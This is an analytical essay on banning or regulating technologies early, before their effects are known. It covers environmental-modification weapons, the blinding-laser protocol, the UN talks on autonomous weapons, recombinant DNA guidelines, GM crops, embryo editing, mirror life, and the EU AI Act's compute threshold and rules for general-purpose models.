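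Weather weapons are a less clear example of an early ban, because the United States tried one before the ban. From 1967 to 1972 its aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. Nobody could establish how much extra rain fell. In 1972 the US government renounced the use of the environment as a weapon, and the Environmental Modification Convention followed in 1977. It bans hostile techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or roughly a season, so the convention does not ban all hostile rainmaking.

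Scharre and Lamberth count the convention as a success and say that environmental weapons would undoubtedly have military value. This seems to overstate their value, since no army knew how to steer a hurricane or set off an earthquake, and the one large attempt to change the weather had produced doubtful results.

Later environmental damage in war has mostly fallen outside the convention, which covers the deliberate manipulation of natural processes. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, and in 2023 an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam in Russian-controlled Ukraine, but burning a well or blowing up a dam is closer to ordinary demolition. A better test may come if governments use geoengineering to cool the planet. Because the convention permits peaceful uses, a country that blamed its drought on a neighbour's geoengineering would have to show that the neighbour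 had acted with hostile intent.

### Blinding lasers

Laser weapons, unlike missile bases on the seabed, already existed when governments banned blinding lasers in 1995. The Royal Navy had taken lasers to the Falklands War in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots, though it did not use them. The United States had sent two prototypes of a vehicle-mounted laser to the Gulf in 1991. British ground troops in the same war wore protective goggles because their commanders believed Iraq had Soviet-made lasers. American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran-Iraq War.

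By 1995 some of these weapons were close to large-scale use. The Chinese arms company Norinco was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. The US Army was about to buy the first 75 of a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. It was officially meant to find and disable enemy sights, but it could also blind anyone looking through them.

Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban on blinding lasers since the 1980s. They argued that blinding a soldier for life was cruel and unnecessary, because an army needs only to put him out of action for a while. The United States resisted until September 1995, when it renounced lasers designed to blind permanently. In October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are excessively cruel or indiscriminate, adopted a protocol banning them.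 The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the same month.

The protocol forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". That phrase closes the kind of gap that "sole object" had left in the gas declaration. The ban does not mention power or wavelength, so engineers cannot escape it by inventing a new kind of laser. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on new weapons are more likely to last if they refer to a weapon's intended effect, because drafters are bad at predicting technical details.

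But the protocol is also narrow. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses, not the eyes of a soldier looking through binoculars. It does not prohibit blinding that is a side effect of a lawful use of lasers, such as disabling a tank's sights. Its members promise not to use or transfer blinding lasers, but they may make and store them, and no inspectors check what they have.

The protocol also permits *dazzlers*, lasers that blind people only temporarily. Soldiers use them to warn drivers approaching a checkpoint, for example. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds depends partly on distance. If a beam widens steadily as it travels, the light reaching an eye falls with the square of the distance, so an eye 50 metres away receives 100 times as much as one 500 metres away. A laser that is safe at the longer distance may do lasting damage at the shorter one. Manufacturers can fit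 a rangefinder that reduces the power when someone is close. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a laser without one was a badly designed dazzler or a disguised weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that no army had fielded blinding lasers, although many could have. More than 100 countries have joined the protocol banning them. Several incidents have come close to violating it. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two of its airmen. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a laser. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. Several armies are also introducing lasers powerful enough to burn through drones. These could easily blind a person, but the protocol allows them as long as they aren't designed to do so.

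### Do early bans work only on weapons nobody wants?

Sceptics say that governments keep early bans only when they never wanted the weapon. Several cases support this view. In 1980, CCW members banned weapons that injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, such as splinters of glass. These fragments make surgery harder but are no better than detectable ones at stopping an enemy soldier. Nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed were also worse than the alternatives. By contrast, bombing from the air came to look indispensable, and the early rules against it failed.

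Blinding lasers are harder for the sceptics to explain, because one company was selling them and at least one army was buying something very similar. A laser is silent, hits its target almost instantly and does not run out of ammunition. A blinded soldier also needs others to look after him. Scharre and Lamberth have no doubt that such weapons would be useful.

The weapons may not have been very useful, though. A soldier who can aim a laser at somebody can usually shoot him instead. Smoke and fog weaken the beam, and goggles can block it if the enemy knows the wavelength. An order for 75 lasers is also small for an army the size of America's. Most importantly, armies could still use dazzlers and attack enemy sights with lasers, so they gave up only some uses of the technology.

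This refutes the claim that early bans work only on weapons nobody wants, but not the weaker claim that an early ban is likely to hold if armies can do nearly everything they need without the weapon. The ban on expanding bullets also fits the weaker claim.

The protocol probably changed what armies bought. The Pentagon cancelled its laser as governments were agreeing on the ban, though it had already changed its policy the month before under pressure from the campaign for the ban. Without a ban, some armies might have bought thousands of cheap blinding lasers, or they might have lost interest after a few trials. The lack of demand today doesn't show which would have happened. Since 1995 armies have had little reason to train soldiers with blinding lasers or pay engineers to improve them, so the ban may have kept demand low.

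### Autonomous weapons

Members of the convention that produced the laser ban have also been discussing *autonomous weapons* since 2014. These weapons use sensors to select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to the UN's *Final report* (2025), a review conference later set up the group of government experts that has done most of the work since.

At the next review conference, in December 2021, most of the countries present wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) says Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The experts instead received ten days of meetings to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures". In 2023 they got a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots,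 2026).

Support for a treaty grew as the experts' draft took shape. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in 2026. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text good enough to begin negotiations, although the text left out some of the progress the experts had made.

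The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The positions below are as reported by the Turkish outlet Anews, IBTimes UK (*US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*) and WFTV (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | A ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on others |
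| International Committee of the Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people directly, and restrictions on others |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a set of rules for autonomous weapons |
| United States | Non-binding guidelines, drafted over five years |
| Russia and Israel | No binding rules |

The campaigners wanted countries to finish negotiating within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On the first day Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other country supported the demand, but the session could not continue without Russia's agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the final negotiations ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

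The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable. The verb "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, but the experts now have to produce an instrument by a deadline and recommend what legal force it should have. Everyone will still have to agree to their recommendation in 2028, so the governments that resisted binding rules this year can resist them again.

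### What the consensus rule explains

Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 countries on a UN General Assembly committee supported negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the Geneva conference. Support from 98 of the convention's 128 members would have been enough to go ahead under a two-thirds rule like the one the landmine negotiators used in Oslo.

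Yet members adopted the laser protocol under the same consensus rule, within weeks of the United States changing its position. A major power is unlikely to veto a ban on a weapon it can do without. Several powerful armies want to keep the option of using autonomous weapons, and that is a bigger obstacle to a ban than the consensus rule.

Supporters could take the talks to the General Assembly or follow the route that campaigners took on landmines. France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, are among the countries calling for binding rules, and a treaty could restrain them even if Russia and the United States stayed out. It is therefore too dismissive now to warn, as diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) did, that it would be of little use for dozens of countries to ban weapons that none of them made. But members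 might leave if they came to fear an enemy outside the treaty, as some have left the landmine treaty.

### Weapons already in use

The strongest argument for acting quickly is that the time for an early ban is running out, and may already have passed. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as "already a reality". Experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that anyone has used fully autonomous lethal weapons. Activists cited by WFTV claim that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but not on a wide scale.

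The disagreement is partly about definitions. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect, select and shoot down incoming missiles without approval for each shot. It is also partly about evidence, because people who see a drone strike usually cannot tell whether somebody approved it. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays reports of concern about weapons with autonomous features in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, where the amount of human supervision varies.

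The war in Ukraine has also shown why armies might want more autonomy. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can complete an attack alone is valuable where a piloted one fails. Dazzlers could replace much of what blinding lasers offered, but a piloted drone is a much poorer substitute for an autonomous one where jamming is widespread.

Governments therefore don't know what the weapon will become, which is the main difficulty of an early ban, and they are also losing the main advantage of banning early, which is that nobody depends on the weapon yet.

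Limits on software are also hard to check, so Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small drones hunting people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not a person controls them. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not just those with nuclear warheads. But small armed drones are now among the main weapons of both armies in Ukraine, and neither is likely to give them up.

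The campaigners' proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is probably the clearest line available. Like "no gas", it separates weapons by kind, whereas governments could argue indefinitely about how much human control is "meaningful". It would still allow autonomous guns that shoot down missiles. But a drone that attacks a truck may also kill the driver, and governments would have to decide whether the drone had targeted a person.

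## Early rules for biology: gene splicing, modified crops, edited embryos and mirror life

Anyone who bans a weapon before it exists has to guess how it will work. Early rules for civilian technology require the same guesswork, and they also hold back something many people want.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of controlling a new technology as a dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a line quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time a technology is obviously harmful, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of the car, which engineers could have redesigned without much trouble in 1908, when nobody could have predicted smog.

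*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the literal version of the dilemma, in which control is impossible. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. For example, regulators can predict what a new factory's smoke will do even if they have never seen the process inside. Collingridge himself recommended choices that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

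The value of an early rule depends heavily on whether people can change it. Suppose a new technique would bring benefits of 2 a year but has a one in ten chance of doing permanent damage of 100, and two years of careful tests would show whether it is dangerous. A two-year pause gives up benefits of 4 and avoids an expected loss of 10. If the tests show that the technique is safe but nobody manages to lift the pause for another 28 years, the lost benefits total 60.

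### Gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues persuaded him to wait. Within two years other researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would give them DNA from animal viruses. Vermeer cites Berg's later claim that university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed this moratorium.

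About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed cabinets and airlocks, and three grades of biological containment, which could include using weakened bacteria. In the middle biological grade, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Scientists copying random pieces of monkey DNA could use the most secure type of laboratory with this grade of bacteria, or the next most secure with a strain that had also passed tests in animals. The guidelines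 banned some experiments, including releasing modified organisms into the environment.

In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, partly because it survives poorly in the gut. Researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the beginning of 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions.

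The rules hampered some research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a British military laboratory. The start-up Genentech succeeded first with a gene it had made chemically, which the guidelines restricted far less. But the guidelines may have helped to prevent a law, which would have been much harder to relax. Congress considered about a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none.

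*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why control came so easily when so little was known about the risk. The risk came from research that the government funded, so the government could attach conditions to the money. Scientists also belonged to small networks where they could argue about the details. The article adds that success in such cases is open to dispute. If nobody could really estimate the risk, the assessments may have been a ritual, and humanity may have been lucky. This argument is less persuasive for recombinant DNA than for the article's other examples, because researchers tested the specific fear that led to the rules.

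Critics objected that this fear was too narrow. The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Journalists and lawyers attended, but few ecologists or likely opponents of the research did. The omission of weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because five Soviet scientists joined the consensus while their government was building a secret weapons programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

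A broader group might still have reached similar decisions on safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, none of them biologists working in the field. After months of hearings, they let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The narrow agenda made agreement easier because experiments could settle most of the questions on it, but it left the harder questions to later generations.

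### Modified crops

European governments and the United States drew different conclusions from the same science when companies began to modify crops. In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough. Regulators were supposed to judge a plant by its properties rather than by how it was made. The European Union adopted a separate law in 1990 that required approval before anyone planted or sold genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and later added compulsory labels.

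In practice, American regulation also depended on how a product was made. The Department of Agriculture had authority over plant pests, so it usually reviewed a product because the developer had used DNA from one. In 2016 it told the developer of a slow-browning, gene-edited mushroom that it did not need to review the mushroom, which contained no plant-pest DNA.

More than 90 per cent of the maize, soya and cotton that American farmers plant is now genetically modified. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 and planted mainly in Spain. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that it had unduly delayed approvals. Since 2015 EU governments have been able to ban cultivation in their own countries, and more than half have done so. Yet European livestock eat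 large amounts of imported soya, most of it modified, so the rules have restricted cultivation much more than consumption.

Europe's bans on modified crops seem to have prevented little harm to health. In 2016 the American National Academies reviewed two decades of experience and found no substantiated evidence that modified crops were less safe to eat than others. The environmental benefit of the bans is easier to defend. Many American farmers planted crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, then relied on it so heavily that resistant weeds spread across their fields. European farmers largely avoided that mistake, although banning the crops was a very blunt way to prevent it.

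How much Europe gave up by restricting modified crops is also uncertain. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had on average raised yields by 22 per cent and reduced pesticide use by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, where insects do more damage, so Europe probably gave up less than these averages suggest. It also lost research when the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

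Newer *gene-editing* techniques, such as CRISPR, can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants were GMOs under the 1990s definition, so a plant with one deliberate change could need years of assessment. Plants that breeders had altered at random with radiation or chemicals remained exempt because they had a long safety record, even if they carried thousands of mutations.

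In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to exempt edited plants from most of the GMO rules if the changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Seed bags for the exempt plants must carry a label, but food made from them need not. All other edited plants, including any edited to tolerate weedkillers, remain under the existing GMO rules.

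This revision took a long time, though not for lack of evidence. By 2010 the EU had funded more than 130 research projects over 25 years, and the Commission concluded from them that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. But many opponents also disliked corporate control of seeds or wanted farming to stay closer to nature, and safety tests could not resolve those objections. The approval process added to the delay because national governments rarely produced a large enough majority for or against a crop, and the Commission was reluctant to decide for them.

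America also had trouble loosening its rules. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture exempted many gene-edited plants from review, but a federal court struck down the regulation in December 2024 because the department had not adequately justified it.

### Edited embryos

If doctors edit an embryo and it becomes a child, that child can pass the changes on to later generations. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. The United States blocks it indirectly. Since late 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for trials that would start such a pregnancy.

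Scientists had called for a moratorium soon after CRISPR made precise editing practical. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already reliably prevent him from passing it on at conception. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, so nobody knew whether they would protect the girls. A third edited child was born the following year.

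A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Vermeer considers the births a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. China's rules at the time were ministry regulations with weak penalties. In 2021 the country made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

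After the births, prominent scientists called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies, but others thought it unnecessary and unhelpful. As Vermeer recounts, the American National Academies and the World Health Organization then declined to recommend a strict moratorium and proposed conditions and oversight instead. The dispute was partly about safety, but ethics mattered much more than it had at Asilomar. In May 2025 three organisations of researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

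By then, companies were openly interested in editing embryos. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded Manhattan Genomics to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Another American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would first study whether editing could be safe and would not proceed if it could not. Both companies could do much of their preparation legally, because federal law leaves privately funded embryo research largely to the states.

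He Jiankui's violation does not show that the restrictions are useless. Nobody has confirmed another birth from a deliberately edited embryo since then. But demand for medical editing is also low, because most couples at risk can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. When both parents carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. If they have five embryos, the chance that all five have it is about one in a thousand. Editing would help mainly in the rare cases where no healthy embryo is possible, or if parents wanted traits that selection could not give them.

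*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives enhanced intelligence or strength in children as a case where the harm depends on how other people react. If some parents buy an advantage, others may feel obliged to do the same. Laboratory experiments can show how often editing damages an embryo's chromosomes, but not whether it would start a competition among parents.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules, like gloves, come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms. *Mirror life*, which does not yet exist, would be an organism built entirely from these opposite forms, most plausibly a bacterium.

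In December 2024 a group of scientists, several of whom had previously hoped to create a mirror bacterium, warned in *Science* that nobody should. They set out their reasons in a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise germs partly by fitting molecules against them, and viruses that kill bacteria also need a matching surface. A mirror bacterium might escape both, so it could infect people, animals and plants, and most antibiotics would probably fail against it. It would find less food it could use, but it could still live on some nutrients, such as glycerol, that are identical to their mirror images.

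Much of this is extrapolation. In a late 2026 Straits Times commentary, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, academics at the National University of Singapore accept that nobody can confirm the worst outcomes without making the organism. They argue that the possible harm is extreme, while mirror life offers hardly any benefit beyond the achievement of building it. Individual mirror molecules, however, can be useful because enzymes cannot easily break them down, so they last longer in the body. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

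Agreement on mirror life has come unusually quickly. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a terrible idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* describes a statement, signed by funders, policymakers and others, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Mirror Life* adds that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because it would not stop someone who wanted to do harm.

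UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, estimated that a mirror organism was at least a decade away and asked for an international forum to define red lines well before then.

The first major government restriction followed on 20 July with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Scientists who discover that their federally funded work may fall into this category must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to write the detailed guidance.

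The policy leaves large gaps. According to another footnote, stopping such research at every American institution would take a new law. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they apply for money later. Purely computational work is also allowed unless it involves foreign countries or institutions on a list of concern. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting on legislation and treaties now because they take so long.

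Building a mirror bacterium may take less than the estimated decade. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that copied its genome and divided for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell or fully alive, but the first mirror bacterium would also have to be assembled from parts, since it could have no living parent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also warned, according to The Straits Times, that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the work considerably.

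Scientists still disagree about where to stop, especially over the ribosome, the structure in every cell that assembles proteins. Chemists now make mirror proteins laboriously, by joining amino acids and short chains. A mirror ribosome would make long mirror proteins much faster, which would help drug developers, but a mirror bacterium would also need one. The Singapore academics would let work on useful molecules continue and increase scrutiny as researchers combine more of the capabilities a living cell needs.

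### Which rules could change

| Rule | Who can change it | Evidence that people can gather under it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guidelines on gene splicing | The head of the NIH, advised by a committee | Tests with weakened bacteria in secure laboratories | Relaxed within three years |
| EU rules on modified crops | The European Parliament and a large majority of governments | Field trials, and long experience abroad | Mostly unchanged for two decades, then a deal to exempt many edited crops |
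| Bans on pregnancies with edited embryos | Mostly national legislatures | Laboratory studies in some countries, but no births | Stricter in China; still in force elsewhere |
| American funding ban on mirror organisms | The executive branch | Studies of mirror molecules and immune systems | In force since July 2026 |

The NIH guidelines were the easiest to revise because they divided the research by risk, so officials could relax one category without abandoning the rest. They also let researchers study the danger in safe conditions, and the NIH could act on the results without a vote in Congress. The scientists who had to obey the rules wanted to be free of them and knew how to run the tests. This sped up the revision, but it also gave people with a stake in the outcome a large part in deciding it.

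A rule that stops all experiments can also prevent the research that would show whether the rule is wrong. Korzekwa describes this problem in geoengineering, where opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but their opposition to even small experiments is part of the reason nobody has. Laws that allow laboratory work on embryos but forbid pregnancies avoid some of this problem. The American ban on considering applications is less flexible. It expires every year unless Congress renews it, which seems to give Congress a regular chance to revise it, but the ban prevents the agency best able to judge a proposal from examining one. When a House subcommittee dropped the ban in 2019, the full committee restored it within weeks.

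Rules that are easy to change can also be a weakness, since a future American administration could drop the footnote on mirror organisms without Congress's approval. That flexibility is useful for mirror molecules, because officials can adjust the limits as they learn which parts are dangerous. A rule that is hard to repeal seems better for living mirror bacteria, because nobody could be sure of recalling any that escaped.

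## Writing rules for AI systems that do not exist yet

The European Union's AI Act has some rules that are hard to change and some that are easy. Amending most of it takes a vote of the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. But the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, can adjust certain numbers and lists on its own. The law took more than three years to pass, and the technology changed so much in that time that its drafters had to add a new set of rules to the draft.

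### A law sorted by use

In 2018 the Commission began consulting a group of 52 experts. Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* reports that by 2020 policymakers had decided to regulate how people use AI and mostly leave the underlying technology alone. The April 2021 draft therefore sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and set few requirements for the rest, such as spam filters. Margrethe Vestager, who was in charge of EU digital policy, called the draft "future-proof".

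Sorting by use works well when a system has one main purpose. A large language model can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions, and its developer may not know which of these a customer wants. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, returned a draft with 20 pages of comments. He warned that the law would miss anything outside its list of high-risk uses, which was most AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made a similar objection in August 2021, according to Uuk, who works there, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026).

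National governments had started to fill the gap before ChatGPT appeared. According to the Council of the EU's timeline, they agreed on some duties for developers of general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, which was six days after ChatGPT's release. Parliament was slower. In February 2023 Dragos Tudorache, one of its lead negotiators, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered", as The Express Tribune reported. By early May, Parliament's negotiators had agreed on rules for it. That autumn France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules because they feared harm to their own start-ups. The final deal, in December 2023, divided general-purpose models into two tiers.

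Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Uuk argues that this history refutes the familiar claim that ChatGPT made the law obsolete. He is right that the EU adapted in time, but it could do so because the law had not yet passed. If negotiators had finished in the summer of 2022, the EU would have had to amend it. The Act's first amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, and it mainly postponed duties. Adding contested new duties would probably have taken longer.

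### How a number ages

The drafters chose a *compute threshold* to identify the most capable models early. This is a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach that total in about 29 days.

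The threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than one would expect from the total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering, for example, how many people use it, how autonomously it acts and what tools it can operate.

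A fixed threshold goes out of date because training runs keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be one-fifth of the frontier after one year and one twenty-fifth after two. The EU's threshold started a little below the compute used to train GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023. The table compares fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's release with the largest training runs that Epoch AI could identify.

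| Date | Projected frontier (operations) | EU line as a share of the projection | Largest known run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About 1/2 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^26 | About 1/10 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10^25 |
| March 2025 | 5.3 × 10^26 | About 1/50 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 |
| March 2026 | 2.6 × 10^27 | About 1/260 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 |

The projection fits well in 2025 and then overshoots. Developers publish few figures, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about. Growth in training compute also seems to have slowed for a while. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to OpenAI's habit of increasing training compute with each generation, and expects the trend to resume. Even if Grok 4 is still the largest run, the EU's threshold is one-fiftieth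 of its training compute.

A threshold that low covers many more models than its drafters had in mind. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold, from a dozen developers including the Saudi oil company Aramco, and could not rule out another 22. Many of the compute estimates are rough. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

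*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Some may fall outside the Act, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the rest, employs only about 125 people. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that regulators who rely on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising it.

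Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's official explanation, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that definition, the threshold should rise as those models improve. But a model that can help somebody make a nerve agent is still dangerous after a better model appears. If the law is meant to prevent a fixed kind of harm, regulators should raise the threshold only as defences improve or as tests show that the models below it are safe.

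A fixed compute threshold can also become too high, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and better methods halve the compute it requires every year. Three years later, a developer can reproduce it with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes this objection to relying on compute alone. It adds that some models people could already misuse fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, although the EU's lower threshold covered them.

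The Act provides for both problems by requiring the Commission to change the number "when necessary". The official text still gave 10^25 at the end of July 2026.

### Old duties postponed, new duties enforced

The part of the Act that legislators had worked on longest has been the hardest to put into practice. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the rules.

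The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the details, such as how to test a hiring system for bias, to technical standards. The main reason for the delay was that these standards were late and some governments had not yet appointed the authorities that were supposed to enforce the duties. When it proposed the delay, the European Commission warned that without standards and guidance the duties would cost businesses much more and slow innovation.

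The rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators added near the end, stayed on schedule. They also needed detail, but the AI Office could provide it through a *code of practice*, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. One code for a few dozen developers was also easier to write than standards for every industry that uses AI. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta declined, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

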